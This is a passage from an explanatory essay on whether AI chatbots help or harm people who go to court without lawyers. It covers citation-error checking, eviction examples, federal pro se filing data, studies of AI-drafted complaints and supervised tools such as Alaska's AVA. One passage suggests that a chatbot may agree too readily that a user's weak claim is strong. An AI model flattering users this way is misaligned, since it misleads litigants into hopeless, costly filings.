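| The case does not exist | A citation lookup | 100% |
| The name and citation belong to different cases | A citation lookup | 97.1% |
| The quotation is not exact | The text of the opinion | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | The text and a careful reading | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

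The result for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official pagination, so a better model would not improve it. The test did not include overturned cases as a separate category. The percentages also don't count false alarms, which could lead a litigant to drop a sound argument. But GPT-5 caught 84% of the misrepresented cases, the errors an untrained reader is most likely to miss. Today's best models are considerably stronger.

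In the invented example, a checker that caught 80% of the errors each person had missed would cut the litigant's risk from 14% to 2.8%, close to the lawyer's 2% without a checker. If the lawyer used it too, the lawyer's risk would fall to 0.4%, and the litigant's risk would still be seven times the lawyer's. That ratio would shrink if the checker mostly caught errors that lawyers already catch, which seems likely for fabricated cases and less likely for subtle misreadings.

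Checking an AI's legal answer requires looking up the cases, because a chatbot that relies on memory may invent its confirmation too. In an Indiana case in Charlotin's database, a plaintiff without a lawyer got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more hallucinations. Free Law Project now offers a free connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener directly, but a litigant has to know it exists and set it up.

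Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that others take on part of the work, with AI companies building citation checks into the free versions of their chatbots and courts screening documents at or before filing. Early screening would help most, because a litigant could correct a false citation before the other side had to answer it. Liu and colleagues also want courts to provide free access to all published opinions, which would help both people and automatic checkers. But free access for readers is not enough for the checkers, because a free site can still bar AI agents from searching its collection, as CanLII did when they wrote.

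## When AI could still widen access to justice

For many litigants, the alternative to a flawed chatbot is no help rather than a lawyer. This is a serious objection to the pessimism of Dahl and colleagues, who compared the models' answers with the law, not with what people do when they have nobody to ask. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice* points out that many court users turn to AI because they have few other options, not simply for convenience.

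Dahl and his co-authors wrote that many lawyers "rightly regard" language models as promising for people who cannot get proper representation, but that the models would first have to "actually know the law." If that means knowing it as reliably as a lawyer does, the standard is too high, because a less reliable tool could still leave people better off than they would have been alone.

### What a flawed chatbot replaces

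Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 tenants face eviction and all have a good defense. Without help, 30 file an answer with the court in time, and 15 keep their homes. With a chatbot, 60 file in time. The chatbot misleads 20 of them into making a hopeless argument, and they lose. Half of the other 40 win, so 20 tenants keep their homes. A lawyer would have misled far fewer, but five more tenants keep their homes than would have without help.

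The answer changes if some of the misled tenants had a better option. If 10 of them would otherwise have paid the rent they owed and stayed, 25 tenants would have kept their homes without the chatbot, so it would have done net harm.

Something similar may have happened in an Arizona study that did not involve AI. Researchers sent tenants a link to a website where they could look up their case, explore defenses and fill in an answer. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025), the website had no effect on attendance or case outcomes overall. But Hispanic tenants who got the link were more likely to receive an order removing them from their homes, and corporate landlords were less likely to drop their cases against tenants who got it. The researchers suggest that some tenants who would have paid or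 settled decided to fight instead, and that their landlords retaliated. Subgroup results are less certain than overall results, but the study shows that giving tenants some help does not always leave them better off.

Some people without lawyers could find help without a chatbot. In the test of questions about government services, people with a search engine and unlimited time were more accurate than any of the ten models. A tenant who would otherwise have read the court's website could do worse with a chatbot.

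To find out whether chatbots do net harm, researchers would have to offer one to some litigants at random and compare the outcomes of both groups' cases. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered a randomized trial with tenants in Los Angeles that will measure suitable outcomes, which an error rate cannot show. They will count how many tenants file an answer, find a lawyer, lose by default, have their case dismissed or receive an eviction order.

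### What would have to be true

Dahl and colleagues write that an ideal model would know local law best, correct users who start from a mistaken premise, and be only as confident as its accuracy justifies. They also want users to be better educated and developers to disclose which kinds of error they chose to minimize.

They think education would help less with local law and complex questions, which they call "more intractable." This is probably because users can control what they ask and how much they trust the answer, but not what information the model has. The tenant with the broken heater could learn to ask "What do I have to do before I withhold rent?" instead of "Which case lets me stop paying?", but that wouldn't help if the model had her state's notice rule wrong.

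Education also has to reach people before they file. Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, notes that many courts have no contact with litigants until they file, and by then a chatbot may already have written the complaint. A Colorado court subcommittee on AI and self-represented parties argued that the right to use AI tools means little to people who lack the "genuine capacity" to use them effectively (Colorado Judicial Branch, 2026).

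Disclosure would be the easiest condition for developers to meet. Dahl and his co-authors argue that litigants can decide whether to trust a model only if they know which errors its developer tried hardest to prevent. But a technical statement about trade-offs would be useless to most tenants, who would get more help from a plain notice that a chatbot does not cover city housing rules.

Dahl and his coauthors also expect companies with money and data to have an advantage in building reliable legal models for private use. This could increase inequality even if chatbots help people without lawyers.

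### Why retrieval is only a partial cure

Dahl and colleagues thought that giving a model legal documents to search was a promising way to fill gaps in its knowledge of local law, but they doubted that it would solve the problem. The system has to find the right documents, which is hard when a question is vague, and someone has to keep the collection up to date.

A retrieval system also needs some way to tell which law is current and which applies in the user's court. A case may match a litigant's question perfectly but have been overruled. The federal courts of appeals can also disagree with each other, which lawyers call a circuit split. If the court for California's region allows a claim and the court for Texas's region rejects it, a litigant in Los Angeles needs the first ruling, even if the second matches the question more closely.

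Later work supports these doubts. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that legal AI systems that use retrieval now tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, whereas earlier models invented citations. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool whose developers decided not to search all case law, partly because about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are reversed on appeal. The tool instead searches public defenders' earlier briefs and internal documents, including staff alerts about overturned cases.

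Retrieval can work well for local law when the tool is designed for that law. *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, which Daniel Ho co-wrote, tested three research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Always answering yes would have been right half the time. Westlaw's AI survey tool scored 58% and Lexis+ AI 64%. STARA, which some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after the researchers corrected mistakes in the answer key, but they made those corrections only for STARA, so 83% is the fairer comparison with the other two.

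STARA keeps each provision together with the definitions and cross-references that affect its meaning. This made a difference on a question about whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments. STARA correctly found no such power in Alaska's statutes, while Westlaw's tool wrongly cited unrelated sections as granting it. STARA was still wrong on about one question in twelve after the corrections, and the questions were about statutes, with no conflicting court decisions to reconcile.

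### What has happened in federal court

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so researchers cannot easily run a controlled experiment on its effect on the courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, instead tracked more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since late 2004, leaving out prisoners' cases. For most of that time, about 11% of the cases involved someone without a lawyer, but the share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The share is much higher when prisoners' cases are included, because prisoners usually file without a lawyer.

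The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year before fiscal 2023 to about 41,500 in fiscal 2025. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, which suggests that many of the new litigants would otherwise have stayed out of court rather than hired a lawyer. Most of the growth was in areas where people often filed alone even before ChatGPT, such as civil rights and consumer credit. The pro se share barely changed in complex fields such as patents. People seem to be going to court alone mainly where the drafting is easiest, so the growth is little evidence of how well AI handles complex law.

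Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, while the number of cases with only a pro se defendant fell slightly. Tenants facing eviction and people sued over debts are defendants, and most of their cases are in state courts, which the study did not cover. The study therefore cannot show whether AI has helped people with the most common legal problems.

Shah and Levy also compared how pro se cases ended before and after ChatGPT's release, counting only those resolved within 180 days of filing:

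| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Pro se party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Pro se party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Losses and dismissals together fell from about 79% to 76%, but these results should have become clearly worse if AI had mainly drawn weak cases into court. Settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900 by mid-2025 because there were so many more cases. However, the data do not include the value of the settlements or the outcomes of slower cases, which may end differently.

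The study is descriptive, and its outcome figures combine litigants who used AI with those who did not, so they cannot show that AI caused either the growth or the changes in results. Levy said only that "it seems like access has gone up" in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* takes a more hopeful view of the outcomes, emphasizing that people without lawyers are losing less often and settling more often. It is also more skeptical of AI's role, accepting that AI may not be the reason for these changes. It objects to Shah and Levy's description of these cases as a burden on the courts, since the litigants are using the only help they can afford.

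The hopeful reading has some support, because many more people reached court and results did not get worse overall. But the response leaves out the rise in dismissals, which offsets half of the fall in losses. The burden on courts is also real, whoever is to blame for it. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases generated more than two and a half times as many docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) per court as before ChatGPT, though they did not yet take longer to resolve.

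The response is right that other causes could explain some of the growth, but not all of it. Household debt has risen, but people who fall behind on debts are usually defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. Federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, which may have left more people to sue on their own. That could have contributed to the large rise that year, but not to the one in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration.

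The response also expresses doubt that software can reliably detect AI-written text. This affects Shah and Levy's separate check of 1,600 complaints, which included both lawyers' and pro se complaints, but not their counts of cases or outcomes.

### Whether AI-written complaints do worse

Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, tried to identify likely AI users among people who filed pro se complaints in civil rights and certain other federal cases. The study flagged complaints with unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many of the words that chatbots favor. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also met this test, so a flag suggests AI use but does not prove it.

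Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. These figures cover complaints filed after ChatGPT's release that did not use a court's standard form. The flagged complaints had looked stronger, with a median of 6 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. They won 6.4% of their judgments, compared with 8.4% for the rest, but they had only three wins in 47 judgments, far too few to show a difference.

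AI could produce a higher dismissal rate without hurting anyone's case, by changing who files. Suppose courts dismiss half of the complaints people write without AI. Forty people use AI, and 20 of them would have sued anyway. AI improves their complaints, so courts dismiss 8 instead of 10. The other 20 would not have sued without AI, and their claims are weaker, so courts dismiss 16. The dismissal rate among AI users is 24 out of 40, or 60%, compared with 50% for everyone else. Yet AI helps two of the people who would have sued anyway avoid dismissal, and four of the new plaintiffs also get past it.

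Selection of this kind is plausible, because 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. Timing may also have widened the gap. AI use grew over the period, so flagged cases were probably newer on average. Many recent cases were still pending, as Cohen-Sasson warns, so the recent cases that had ended were disproportionately those that ended quickly.

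But selection does not rule out harm from AI. The 16 new plaintiffs whose cases failed in the example each lost time and perhaps the $405 federal filing fee. Cohen-Sasson suggests that a chatbot may have agreed too readily that a weak claim was strong, which is the mistaken-premise problem again. Chatbots may also add citations and legal language without supplying the specific facts that a judge looks for. The study cannot separate these explanations.

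Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has widened "access to drafting" more clearly than access to a remedy. Filing can still have value for someone who loses, because a court has at least received the complaint. The poorest litigants do not seem to have gained the most, since the share of pro se cases with a waived filing fee fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But with so many more cases, the number of people with fee waivers probably still rose.

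### What supervised tools have achieved

A trained person between the AI and the litigant could catch some of the errors that litigants miss. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people in a legal-aid field study paid AI tools for one to two months. Chien and Kim report that 90% said they had become more productive, but only a quarter described the increase as medium to high, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*. These self-reported estimates do not show whether clients got better results. The study also could not compare working with AI to working without it, because all the participants had AI and the researchers randomized only who got extra support in using it.

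A later trial measured accuracy directly, though for advice on public benefits rather than court cases. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a randomized trial with 125 caseworkers who help clients apply for programs such as Medicaid. They estimated that seeing the chatbot's answers improved accuracy by 40% on average, with larger gains on harder questions. The questions were hypothetical but drew on real experiences. Nava, the company that built the chatbot, ran the evaluation with researchers from Georgetown and Cornell.

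This tool comes close to meeting several of Dahl and colleagues' conditions. It answers only from sources its developers have vetted, which addresses local law as long as those sources are complete and current. It links to the sources, and when a question is out of scope, it is designed to say that it doesn't know. This helps limit overconfidence, but it does not show that the chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy on the questions it does answer. A caseworker may notice a client's mistaken premise, but the published results do not include a test of this.

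In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County, 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. The heaviest users were at sites that took an active part in training, and overall use declined over time. The chatbot's answers required a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade, so many clients would have struggled with them without a caseworker to explain them.

Alaska's courts have tried to help people directly with a chatbot called AVA, which covers only probate, the process of settling a dead person's estate. It links each answer to the court's own pages and warns that it may make mistakes, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. Even with this narrow scope, AVA made mistakes during development. It told people looking for legal help to try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but the state has no law school, according to NBC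 News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*. The project was planned for three months but took more than a year, according to Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed*.

Court Leader (2026) reports that the team checked AVA's answers to 91 questions and later kept 15 of those questions for continued testing. These tests can show whether AVA gives correct answers, but not whether families settle estates faster or with fewer mistakes. Few justice tools have had even this much public scrutiny. In the United Kingdom, the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026) found a public evaluation for only 7 of 45 AI tools.

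Rules against unlicensed legal practice also limit what such tools can do. American states generally let only lawyers advise people on their own cases, so a court's chatbot can only explain procedures and forms. Chien and Kim suggest that regulators explore "sandboxes," in which approved services can operate under relaxed rules, and a voluntary seal of approval for legal-aid chatbots. They think legal-aid lawyers could reach far more people by directing chatbots than by using AI in their own work.
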